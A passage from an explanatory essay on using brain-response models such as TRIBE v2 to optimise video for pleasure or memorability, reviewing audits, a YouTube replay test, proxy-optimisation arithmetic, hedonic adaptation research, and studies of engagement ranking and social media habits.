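The most ambitious model of this kind is Meta's TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) describe in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. They built it on three existing neural networks without changing their parameters. One network processes the last four seconds of video, another processes the sound, and a language model processes the transcript, with up to 1,024 earlier words as context. Twice a second, TRIBE v2 compresses each network's output to 384 numbers and joins the results into a list of 1,152.

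A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then combines these lists over windows of 100 seconds. A final layer converts the result into predicted fMRI activity for each second at 20,484 points on the brain's surface. This layer has separate weights for each person in the training data. In a tenth of the training cases, the model uses a shared set of weights instead, so that it learns to predict a typical response for people it has no data on.

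d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model on 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people. Four of them supplied about 60% of those hours, mostly by watching the sitcom *Friends*. The researchers kept another 695 people for testing. Some later papers mistakenly describe the project's full dataset, over 1,000 hours from 720 people, as the training data.

Meta says the model will let researchers test ideas about the brain without needing human subjects for every experiment. The model's licence forbids commercial use by other companies but does not restrict Meta.

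### Accuracy on new films and new people

The first version, described in *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), already did well on unfamiliar material. Trained on brain recordings from four people, it outperformed the entries of more than 260 other teams in a competition to predict activity in 1,000 areas of the brain. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.32 for a season of *Friends* that was not in its training data, and at 0.21 on average for films unlike those it was trained on. The correlation was lowest, at 0.17, for a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

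Noise in the scans limits how high these correlations can go. Dividing each by the highest correlation the noise allows gives an average of 0.54. The paper describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model explains about 30%.

To test TRIBE v2 on new people, the 2026 paper compared its predictions with the average response of everyone who had seen the same film or heard the same story. In the group with the clearest recordings, the correlation was nearly 0.4, about twice the correlation between the median person's scan and the group average. This is impressive, but the comparison favours the model because its output has none of the noise found in a single scan.

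An optimiser aimed at one person would need to predict that person's response rather than the average. After further training on up to an hour of someone's own scans, TRIBE v2 predicted that person's brain activity two to four times as well as a simpler model trained from scratch on the same person. Sahu and Pandey found that the public release contains no person-specific parameters, so it predicts the same response for everyone. To personalise it, a company would have to scan each customer or find a cheaper substitute.

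Accuracy will probably improve, since in d'Ascoli and colleagues' tests it rose steadily with the number of training hours and had not levelled off. *RABBiT* (2026), a model that specialises in speech, has already outperformed TRIBE v2 in visual areas of the brain when both received only the audio of a story.

### Deep reward areas

The version in the 2026 paper also predicts activity in eight regions below the cortex, including the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the pallidum, so it covers some of the areas that reward researchers examine first. Its accuracy in these eight regions is two to three times lower than in the cortex, though better than chance in most of them.

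One of the eight is the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities with no neurons. The paper still finds that sound and text predict the signal in parts of them. The most likely explanations are that signal spills over from neighbouring tissue or that the stimuli affect blood flow and breathing. Either could also inflate the scores for small regions such as the accumbens.

The public release covers only the cortex. Fernandez's *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)* is an add-on that predicts activity below the cortex from short videos, and Fernandez lists "Make the brain watch reels" among its uses. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.165 with recordings on test data, and no one has reviewed it. Much of the activity in the nucleus accumbens relates to wanting rather than pleasure, so even a perfect prediction of that activity would not be a prediction of pleasure.

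### What the audits found missing

Independent researchers have checked TRIBE v2 against well-established facts about the brain. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested the model with patterns in different parts of the visual field. In a real brain, the left half of the visual cortex responds to the right half of the scene, and neighbouring points in the cortex respond to neighbouring places in the scene. TRIBE v2 predicted neither effect. Strawa had expected this because the model averages its video features over the whole frame before making a prediction.

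The failure with sound was less expected. Different parts of the human auditory cortex respond most strongly to different pitches, but in TRIBE v2's predictions these pitches spanned only 0.14 of an octave. Strawa checked the method on a simulated brain with a normal pitch map, where they spanned two octaves. The model may still be useful for music, since it could respond to melody in some other way, but this result is a reason to distrust a song optimised using its predictions.

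Motion was a clear success. Of the points that responded most strongly to moving dots, 22% fell within the area known for detecting motion, which makes up only 0.42% of the cortex.

In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) used a neural encoding model to repeat an fMRI experiment in which people had answered questions about two types of chart. For 11 of 14 cortical areas, the model correctly predicted which chart would produce more activity. If each prediction were an independent coin toss, at least 11 would be correct about 3% of the time. The areas aren't independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests. Agreement was best in visual areas, while the differences the model predicted at the front of the brain were close to zero. One reason may be that the model was given only the charts, without the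 questions people had to answer about them.

A larger limitation is that the model treats the brain as a passive observer, as d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge. The modelled brain has no goals, and because the model's input covers only the last few minutes, it has no record of what a viewer watched yesterday. It would predict the same response to a joke on the hundredth evening as on the first, so an optimiser that relied on it would not account for people getting bored.

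### The test against YouTube replays

In an experiment published in July 2026, Sahu and Pandey tested whether they could use predicted brain activity to identify the moments of a video that people replay. YouTube publishes a "most replayed" graph for many popular videos. They took 48 of these videos, including music, lectures, comedy and cookery, and ran the first minute of each through the model. They call the model TRIBE and cite the 2025 paper, but the release they name is TRIBE v2.

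For each second t, they reduced the predictions to a single number:

eₜ = √( (1/V) Σ Pₜᵥ² )

Here Pₜᵥ is the predicted activity at point v, and V is the number of points. The result is large when a video strongly raises or lowers predicted activity in the cortex, whether or not the viewer enjoys it.

Viewers often replay the beginning of a video, and predicted activity often declines over a clip, so the two curves can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the content. Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted a smooth trend over time to each curve, subtracted it and correlated what remained. The average correlation was 0.058, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.23). Loudness alone did about as well, at 0.040. Looking only at particular brain networks, or at areas of the cortex associated with value, did not help.

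One model was trained on the other videos to convert predicted brain activity into replays, but it learned only the typical shape of a replay graph. Its correlation of 0.47 initially looked like a positive finding, but a control that ignored the brain predictions and guessed the average replay curve of the other videos also achieved 0.47. Anyone selling a "neural" predictor of engagement should have to show that it beats this control.

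The average correlation was near zero, but the test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Sahu and Pandey had chosen 0.10 in advance as the smallest correlation worth caring about, and the 90% confidence interval, from −0.02 to 0.14, includes that value. The data exclude an average correlation above about 0.14. Noise in the replay graphs doesn't explain the low correlation, because a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.9.

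Sahu and Pandey's main caveat is that the model's surface map leaves out the nucleus accumbens and the areas around it, which have the best record of forecasting behaviour from *measured* brain activity. They cite a 2012 study by Berns and Moore, in which activity in the accumbens and related areas helped predict which songs became popular, and a 2017 study by Genevsky and colleagues, in which it helped predict which crowdfunding projects succeeded. In another 2017 study, by Scholz and colleagues, activity in value-related areas predicted which newspaper articles people shared.

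The null result doesn't contradict these findings. Those studies used real scans, included deep brain areas and compared whole songs or articles, whereas the main replay test compared moments within a video. Sahu and Pandey also ranked whole videos by predicted activity and found no significant relation to views or likes. But this was a weak test, because every video in their sample was already popular, with at least 80,000 views.

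There is also reason to expect measured activity to do better than predicted activity, because a scan can pick up something about a viewer's reaction that nobody could have worked out from the video. A prediction depends only on the video and on what the model learned in training, so it adds no new information about the viewer. A platform with billions of viewing records could train a model to predict behaviour directly from video, as engagement ranking more or less does already. Simulating the brain's response first would be worthwhile only if brain data gave the model information that behaviour doesn't reveal. Pleasure, as distinct from wanting, might be one example, but replays cannot test this because people replay moments they didn't catch as well as moments they loved.

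### Replacing the viewer in the loop

Researchers have begun to optimise generated media using predictions of brain activity. Chen and colleagues optimised still images for predicted activity in the amygdala, and *NEvo* (2026) evolves written prompts to produce videos that should activate a chosen part of the visual system. *From Seeing to Remembering* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026) went further, aiming to make videos easier for people to remember.

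They first took videos whose memorability other researchers had measured, and used TRIBE v2 to predict the activity each would cause in 200 cortical regions. They then fitted a weight to each region so that the weighted sum matched the memory scores. On new videos, this sum correlated with the human scores at 0.64. (They had chosen the videos to cover the range of scores evenly, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in a random sample.)

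In the loop, a language model writes a prompt, a generator turns it into a five-second video, and the brain model scores the result. The language model then rewrites the prompt using the score and notes on which brain regions contributed most to it. This happens 20 times. No gradient reaches the generator, so this is the cruder method that Karpathy thought might be strong enough. One prompt about a fox leaping through snow became a close-up tracking shot of the fox plunging face first into a drift. Close-ups and sudden movement generally raised the score.

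Thirty people then watched a stream of videos and pressed a key when they recognised one from earlier. They recognised 85% of the optimised videos, compared with 77% of those from a leading commercial generator instructed to make its videos memorable. This is the best evidence so far that optimising against a simulated brain can affect real ones. However, the two sets of videos came from different generators, and Dang and colleagues did not test people on videos from their own generator without the brain feedback, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the simulated brain.

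One could adapt this method from memory to pleasure by fitting new weights to a set of videos that people had rated for pleasure. The rest of the loop would stay the same. How well this would work depends on how closely the weighted sum tracks real pleasure.

### The best of a thousand

The cost of a weak proxy is easy to calculate when an optimiser only chooses among existing items. Let L be the pleasure that an item gives and P its proxy score, both in standard deviations from the average. If L and P are jointly normal and have a correlation of ρ, the expected pleasure from an item with score p is

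E[L | P = p] = ρp

The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.3, the expected pleasure from the item with that score is 0.3 × 3.24, or about 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect measure of pleasure, it would be 3.24.

| Correlation between proxy and pleasure | Pleasure gained from the best of 1,000 | Pleasure gained from the best of 1,000,000 |
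|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 1.0 | 3.24 | 4.86 |

A correlation of 0.3 is optimistic, since the brain signature of pleasantness that Lee and colleagues built from real scans reached about 0.10. Searching a catalogue a thousand times larger increases the gain by only half. It also takes a lot of computation. Scoring a million clips, at ten minutes of processing each, would keep 1,000 processors busy for about a week.

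Someone who could judge their own enjoyment perfectly would do slightly better than this by trying nine random clips and keeping their favourite, with an expected gain of 1.49. Real people judge their enjoyment imperfectly, but they don't have to judge it very well to do about as well as a proxy this weak. About one time in six, the proxy's top choice among 1,000 items would give less pleasure than an average item.

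### When the optimiser makes the content

These figures assume that the proxy's only fault is imprecision. The problem can be worse with a generator, because it isn't limited to ordinary items. In the example above, about 0.29 of the winning score of 3.24 comes from pleasure, and the other 2.95 comes from everything else that moves the proxy. An optimiser that can create new material will raise whichever part is easier to raise, and the part that isn't pleasure can rise much further.

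Strawa's audit contains a small example of what an optimiser might find. The test videos for motion had a silent soundtrack. When Strawa removed it, a viewer could not hear any difference, but the share of the most responsive points in the model's prediction that fell in the motion area dropped from 22% to 11%. An optimiser with access to the gradient could look for thousands of such changes at once. Image classifiers can also be made confidently wrong by pixel changes too slight for a person to notice.

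An ordinary validation study might not reveal the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising the proxy score by x standard deviations changes real pleasure by

L = 0.3x − 0.01x²

At x = 3, near the top of an ordinary sample, the second term reduces pleasure by only 0.09, and the proxy looks sound. Pleasure peaks at x = 15. Beyond x = 30, the optimised material gives less pleasure than an average item, although its score is still rising.

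Averaging many readings reduces scanner noise, but it doesn't correct an encoding model's errors, because a fixed model makes the same mistake about the same video every time. A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Like Chen and colleagues, Dang and colleagues used one as a check, in their case an independent predictor of memorability. Their loop raised the memory score it was maximising from 0.76 to 0.91, while the independent score rose from 0.85 to 0.87. The scales differ, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but it is at least reassuring that both scores rose.

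A company could also stop the optimiser before it gets far from familiar material, but it would then give up most of the extraordinary pleasure it was seeking. Or it could show the optimised videos to people, collect their ratings and retrain the model on those ratings. This would correct the errors the optimiser has found so far, but the company would again need the slow, easily bored viewers the model was meant to replace, though perhaps far fewer of them.

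## Long-term studies of happiness and adaptation

When a viewer gets bored of one video, a generator can make another. It is harder to keep pleasing people if they get used to a whole level of pleasure, so that a feed much better than ordinary life soon feels ordinary. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation and have studied it for more than fifty years, mostly by asking people how happy they are after marriages, accidents, job losses and lottery wins. None of these events resembles using a brain-computer interface, but they provide the best evidence on whether a large improvement in someone's life keeps feeling like one.

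### The treadmill and the lottery winners

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed the hedonic treadmill in 1971. They thought happiness works rather like smell, as Diener, Lucas and Scollon explain in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006). People soon stop noticing a constant scent, and on this theory their feelings also respond to changes in circumstances and then return to neutral. People keep pursuing the next goal because they wrongly expect it to make them happier for good. The theory explained why external conditions predict happiness so poorly. In the United States, for example, income and happiness correlate at only 0.13.

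In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the study that made the idea famous. They asked winners of the Illinois State Lottery, people paralysed in accidents and a control group to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. They also asked how much people enjoyed everyday activities such as watching television or talking with a friend.

| Group | People | Present happiness | Enjoyment of everyday activities |
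|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The accident victims were much less happy than the controls. Diener and colleagues calculate the gap as about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider large. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion, often drawn in popular accounts, that winning a fortune and losing the use of one's legs make no lasting difference to happiness.

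The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, but 22 people in each group is too few to show that the groups were equally happy. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the result into an effect per $100,000 won. Multiplying its figures by the average prize, $1.18 million in 2011 prices, gives the winners an advantage of 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.7. The original results are therefore compatible with the lottery having raised winners' happiness by almost as much as paralysis lowered that of the accident victims.

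A larger weakness is that the study was *cross-sectional*: it compared different people at one time. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won. Memory is a poor substitute for such a measurement. The accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, while the controls rated theirs at 3.32. The victims had probably been no happier than most people, but remembered their old lives as better once they were in hospital.

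### Following the same people for years

A *panel study* avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly, usually once a year, so researchers can compare each person's answers before and after an event. Diener and colleagues used several such studies to revise the treadmill theory. Most people are moderately happy rather than neutral, so the level they return to is positive. This level also differs from person to person, partly for genetic reasons.

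The level can change too. In a German panel that ran for 17 years, 24% of people reported significantly different happiness in the last five years from the first five, and 9% had moved by roughly two standard deviations or more. How completely people adapted depended on what had happened to them:

- Marriage raised life satisfaction for a while, after which the average returned to its earlier level.
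- Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover, and even then not quite completely.
- People who lost their jobs remained less satisfied, even after they had found new ones.
- People certified as fully disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before, with very little sign of adaptation over an average of seven years.

In an earlier British study, Lindqvist and colleagues also found that unemployment was the exception among five major life events. The others generally had large short-term effects that later became much smaller.

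After marriage, some people remained well above their earlier level of satisfaction for years, and others remained below it. The standard deviation of these changes was almost as large as that of people's initial satisfaction. If the changes were normally distributed around zero, roughly one person in seven would end up more satisfied by at least one standard deviation of initial satisfaction. Some of this spread must come from measurement error and other events in people's lives, but an average change of zero clearly doesn't mean that everybody adapts.

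Feelings and judgements can also change independently. Diener and colleagues cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after their accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. They may still have been less happy than before the accident, and other studies find that people with such injuries are less happy than the general population.

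### Money that arrives by chance

Panel studies still leave doubt about cause, because people who marry or lose their jobs may differ in other ways from those who do not. Studies of lottery players remove most of this doubt, because chance decides who wins how much.

Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players only with others who had the same chance of winning each prize. For instance, they matched each big winner of one monthly lottery with non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, and the researchers published their analysis plan before seeing the answers.

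Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is comparable to cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute. The effect on satisfaction with one's finances was larger, at 0.067 standard deviations. The effects on general happiness (0.016) and on a mental-health questionnaire about feelings over the previous two weeks (0.013) did not differ significantly from zero.

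The effect on life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people surveyed at least 11 years after the draw, it was 0.058, slightly larger than in the whole sample. This contradicts the original treadmill theory, under which the benefit should have vanished long before. It doesn't show that the benefit grows, because early and late winners may differ in other ways.

The result for feelings is closer to what a pleasure optimiser would target, but it is harder to interpret. The winners may have felt wonderful at first and got used to the money within five years, or the money may never have done much for their daily mood, leaving nothing to adapt to. Nobody surveyed them in those first five years, so the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Earlier lottery studies looked at shorter periods, and some reported very large benefits for mental health, but their estimates were too imprecise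 to help much.

The winners also cut back only modestly on work, and they spent the money slowly. This is mild evidence against the idea that people drop their ordinary pursuits as soon as they can afford more pleasure. The evidence is only mild because money doesn't compete with work and friends for attention the way a video feed does.

### Opponent processes

An optimiser could respond to adaptation more effectively if its designers knew what causes it. Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a mechanism in 1974, called the opponent-process theory. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) includes it among the classical theories of adaptation. According to the theory, a strong feeling sets off a second process that works against it. The first process starts and stops with the stimulus, while the second starts later, takes longer to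 fade and grows stronger with repetition. What a person feels is the first process minus the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug produces a first process of strength 5 and, at first, an opponent process of strength 1. The user's mood is 4 while the drug is working. When it wears off, only the opponent process remains, so their mood is −1 for a while. After many doses, the opponent process has grown to 4. The user's mood now rises only to 1 on the drug and falls to −4 afterwards.

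The theory therefore predicts that heavy users will get little pleasure from the drug and feel much worse without it, which gives them a strong reason to take it again. Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction instead attributes continued use to sensitised wanting, which can make people seek a drug even when they feel no distress without it. Both theories may be true, and under either one, a fall in pleasure would not by itself make someone stop.

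Luhmann and Intelisano also discuss the distinction between a *shift in adaptation level* and *desensitisation*. After a shift, a person needs more to feel good but still notices differences as sharply as before. Someone used to excellent restaurants can still tell a very good meal from an excellent one, and may be fussier about the difference. Desensitisation makes everything feel weaker. Life-satisfaction surveys can't easily separate the two, but an optimiser would have to respond to each differently.

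### Why an agent might be built to adapt

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why a creature should have feelings that fade at all. They simulated simple agents that learn by trial and error, and gave each one an internal reward f that could differ from the reward r it actually found:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Q is what the agent has learned to expect from a given action in a given place. The aspiration level, ρ, is a single standard that the agent applies everywhere. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much the agent is influenced by the reward itself, the reward compared with Q, and the reward compared with ρ. Dubey and colleagues then searched for the weights that led agents to collect the most real reward over their lifetimes.

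In the simplest test, an agent had 2,500 steps to find food in a small grid and stay there. Agents with only the ordinary reward collected 1,322 units on average, while agents that compared each reward with an aspiration level collected 2,097. An empty square gives the ordinary agent neither a reward nor a penalty, so it has no incentive to leave. For an agent with a high aspiration level, each empty square falls short of that level and counts as a penalty, so the agent moves on to one it hasn't tried.

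Expectations became useful when the food moved. An agent that values each step spent at the food at 1, and discounts the future by 1% a step, learns to value that square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When the food disappears, the agent takes a very long time to unlearn this value, and meanwhile it waits in an empty square. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gains only 0.05 from each step, so it values the square at 5 and gives up much sooner. In a grid of the same size as before, with the food moving every 1,250 steps, the ordinary agents collected 840 units, while agents that used both expectations and aspirations collected 2,846.

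If human feelings work like this, adaptation gives some protection against an optimiser. A viewer whose enjoyment has faded starts looking elsewhere, as the agent does. But this protection depends on the viewer finding something better outside the feed. A feed that changes as soon as the viewer gets restless would keep them searching within it.

Aspirations can also rise without making anyone happier. In another simulation, agents chose among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting. The most successful agents raised their aspiration a little at every step, and their internal reward fell even as they collected more. But an agent whose aspiration is too low may never find the food. Dubey and colleagues suggest that moderate unhappiness often goes with good performance.

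These simulations show that adaptation could be useful, but not that evolution produced it for this reason. Dubey and colleagues set the agents' aspiration levels themselves, and acknowledge that their model blurs the distinction between liking and wanting. They treat the internal reward as happiness, although its main function in the model is to steer behaviour.

### A baseline that follows the reward

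A simpler model shows what adaptation would mean for an optimiser. Let felt pleasure p be the reward r minus a baseline b, and let the baseline move a tenth of the way towards the reward at each step:

pₜ = rₜ − bₜ

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + 0.1(rₜ − bₜ)

The baseline starts at 0, the same as the reward from the person's ordinary life. Since most people are moderately happy, a pleasure of 0 here should mean their usual mood, not neutrality. To hold pleasure at 1, the optimiser has to keep the reward 1 above the baseline. The baseline then rises by 0.1 a step, so the reward must too. If the reward is capped at 5, the optimiser reaches the cap at step 40, after which pleasure shrinks by 10% each step.

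| Step | Reward | Baseline | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 41 | 5.0 | 4.10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.65 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 4.88 | 0.12 |

Starting at the maximum would give a pleasure of 5 on the first step, then 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. This is far more exciting at first, but the total comes to 50, exactly the same as for the gradual plan (40 from the first forty steps and 10 from all the rest). In fact no plan can do better. At every step the baseline rises by a tenth of the pleasure felt, so

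total pleasure = 10 × (final baseline − starting baseline)

and the baseline can't rise above 5. If the person then goes back to their old life, with its reward of 0, they feel −5 at first. By the time the baseline has returned to 0, the displeasure also adds up to 50 and has cancelled the whole gain.

Desensitisation would be worse for the optimiser. If each step made every reward feel 10% weaker, the optimiser would have to raise the reward by a growing amount each time to hold pleasure at 1, and the reward needed would exceed the limit of 5 after step 15.

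### Whether adaptation stops the optimiser

This model can be read as good news because it implies that someone who tries to live in permanent bliss ends up feeling ordinary, and that an optimiser with a limited range of rewards can't prevent this. The lottery results on daily feelings fit this reading fairly well. If this reading is right, the argument's second premise fails in the long run, because the pleasure signal does not stay far above its ordinary level.

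But the third premise, that people would keep choosing the optimised material, may still hold. When the baseline has reached 5, the feed gives the viewer a pleasure of 0, while ordinary life gives −5. The viewer no longer enjoys the feed but still prefers it to everything else, because subtracting the same baseline from all options doesn't change their ranking.

This conclusion requires all of a person's activities to share a single baseline. If each activity had its own, the feed would give 5 − 5 = 0 and ordinary life 0 − 0 = 0, so the viewer would lose nothing by switching the feed off. Dubey and colleagues' formula includes both kinds of baseline, an expectation Q specific to each action and an aspiration ρ that applies to everything.

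There is little evidence on whether people judge different parts of life against a shared baseline. The 1978 lottery winners enjoyed everyday activities less than the controls did, as they would if a big win raised a shared baseline, but that comparison has the same weaknesses as the rest of the study. Diener and colleagues report that in an Australian panel, changes in people's satisfaction with their work and with their marriage correlated at 0.48 over eight years, so at most a quarter of the variation in one went with variation in the other. People may therefore have partly separate standards for different parts of life, but the two kinds of satisfaction could also change differently because circumstances at work and at home change for unrelated reasons.

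An optimiser could also try to avoid adaptation by varying or rationing the reward. Suppose it alternates between rewards of 5 and 0. The baseline soon settles at around 2.5, and the viewer feels +2.63 and −2.63 in turn, which sum to zero. But if the bad steps fall between sessions, a company that measures pleasure only while people are watching will record 2.63 every time. Its objective would reward it for making the rest of the viewer's day worse by comparison, even if nobody at the company intended this.

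Rationing could benefit the viewer if they minded the drops less than they enjoyed the rises. If each drop counted only half, the same alternation would leave an average gain of 0.66 a step, indefinitely. But many economists believe that people feel losses more strongly than gains, in which case alternation would do harm. Some evidence supports a gentler version. *Hedonic adaptation*, a reference entry on behavioural economics, cites Mochon and colleagues (2008), who suggest that small, repeated boosts such as exercise or religious practice have a more lasting effect on well-being than major life events. These activities may work for other reasons, such as health and company, so they don't show that a rationed video feed would do the same.

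If the strict treadmill theory were true, the optimiser could not make people lastingly happier, but the panel and lottery studies refute the theory. Still, the lasting improvements they found are small. None of the positive events described here raised average happiness by anything close to the 1.20 standard deviations by which severe disability lowered it. Adaptation is therefore a good reason to doubt that a feed could keep people in ecstasy, but it gives little reason to expect that they would stop using it.

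### From life events to targeted stimuli

People may adapt to an optimised stimulus differently from how they adapt to a marriage. According to theories that Diener and colleagues describe, people adapt to a new circumstance when they stop paying attention to it, and circumstances keep affecting them if they keep attracting attention or can't be explained. If so, the effect of a pay rise on happiness fades because people stop thinking about it. A generator could be trained to attract attention and to change its output whenever attention dropped. However, no one has rigorously tested these theories, and paying constant attention might become tiring.

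Findings about recovery from widowhood or job loss may also not show how fast enjoyment of a feed fades, because someone enjoying a feed has nothing to cope with. Some people recover from bad events by reinterpreting them, looking for support or changing the situation, which is partly why individuals differ so much in how they recover.

Direct stimulation might bypass some of the processes that cause adaptation. Olds's rats showed no tolerance over months of daily stimulation. But people who take opioids regularly often need larger doses to get the same effect, so acting directly on the brain's chemistry does not prevent adaptation and may speed it up. Whether an electrode avoids adaptation depends on where in the brain the adaptation takes place. An electrode in a reward area would bypass adaptation in the visual system, but adaptation in the reward area itself would affect the response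 to both an electrode and a video.

Panel studies also measure life satisfaction only once a year, whereas an optimiser would adjust its output every few seconds. A viewer could adapt to a pleasant video within an hour and lose that adaptation overnight, and annual surveys would not show it. In that case, the viewer could enjoy the first hour every evening for years.

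## Deployed systems trained on human reactions

Social media platforms and chatbots collect reactions from hundreds of millions of people every day, whereas happiness surveys reach the same people once a year at best. Companies use these reactions to decide what people see next. The signal is behaviour, such as a reply, a long pause over a post or a click on a thumbs-up button, and no electrode is involved. These systems are still the closest thing to Karpathy's optimiser that anybody has run on a large scale. Several teams have studied them in ways that separate what people do from what they say they value.

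### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement ranking* orders posts by how likely a user is to react to them. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, among them retweeting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. A system like this typically adds up its predictions:

score = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of reaction k, and wₖ is the weight the company gives to that reaction. Unless the company adds another term, a tweet that draws furious replies scores as high as one that draws grateful replies.

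Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured what difference this makes. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The team also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

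| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

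Ranked tweets made readers feel happier, but also angrier, more anxious and sadder. Milli and colleagues had predicted that happiness would rise and the other three emotions would fall, since platforms choose rankings that bring users back. Engagement seems to track the strength of a feeling better than its pleasantness, much like the brain signature of intensity that rose for both chocolate and burning chilli.

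People preferred the ranked tweets to the recent ones by only 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52 times in 100, or only about 45 times in 100 for political tweets. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company can get more of someone's time without giving them much more of what they say they want.

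The team also ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by what participants said they valued rather than by their behaviour. The top ten contained less anger and made readers happier. It also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

These results come from a single moment in each person's use of Twitter, so they can't show that the ranking changed what anyone wanted. The participants may already have changed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and the "latest tweets" came from accounts they followed. However, Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and others that looked for lasting effects of the Facebook and Instagram rankings on hostility between political camps. It found no significant effect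 between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

### Paying people to put the phone down

To test whether using a feed makes people want it more, an experimenter has to change how much they use it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) did this in *Digital Addiction* with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

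The team offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39% of the comparison group's use. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

About a third of the reduction therefore remained just after the payments ended, and about a fifth remained some weeks later. People had the same options as before, and the payments had been assigned at random, so this is decent evidence that using the apps increases later demand for them. This is a modest preference shift, and the effect was shrinking. Some of it could have come from people deleting an app and not bothering to reinstall it.

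The participants understood the habit but did little about it. They predicted fairly accurately how much they would use the apps after the payments ended. They also knew about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who takes habits into account would start cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. The participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the team's economic model predicted for such a person, and may have been zero.

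In a separate random assignment, some participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept doing so into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Like Portenoy's patient, who had to beg other people to restrict her stimulator, these participants disapproved of their own behaviour, though more mildly, and the tool let them restrict it themselves.

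Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance. According to their model, such problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than double the effect of the limits because each extra minute also strengthens the habit. But the model also implies that people with perfect self-control would still spend about 107 minutes a day on these apps, so most of the use is what people would have chosen in advance.

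The effect varies widely around this average. In a policy brief with the same main title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%. The 31% figure depends on assumptions about how habits decay. Participants volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, so just adding a limit button to a phone would probably have a smaller effect.

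### Training the generator on approval

Twitter's ranking selects from tweets that people have written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, and its maker can use reinforcement learning to train it on how people respond to them. If the reward includes users' ratings, as already happens with text, the company is optimising what the chatbot writes for a human reaction.

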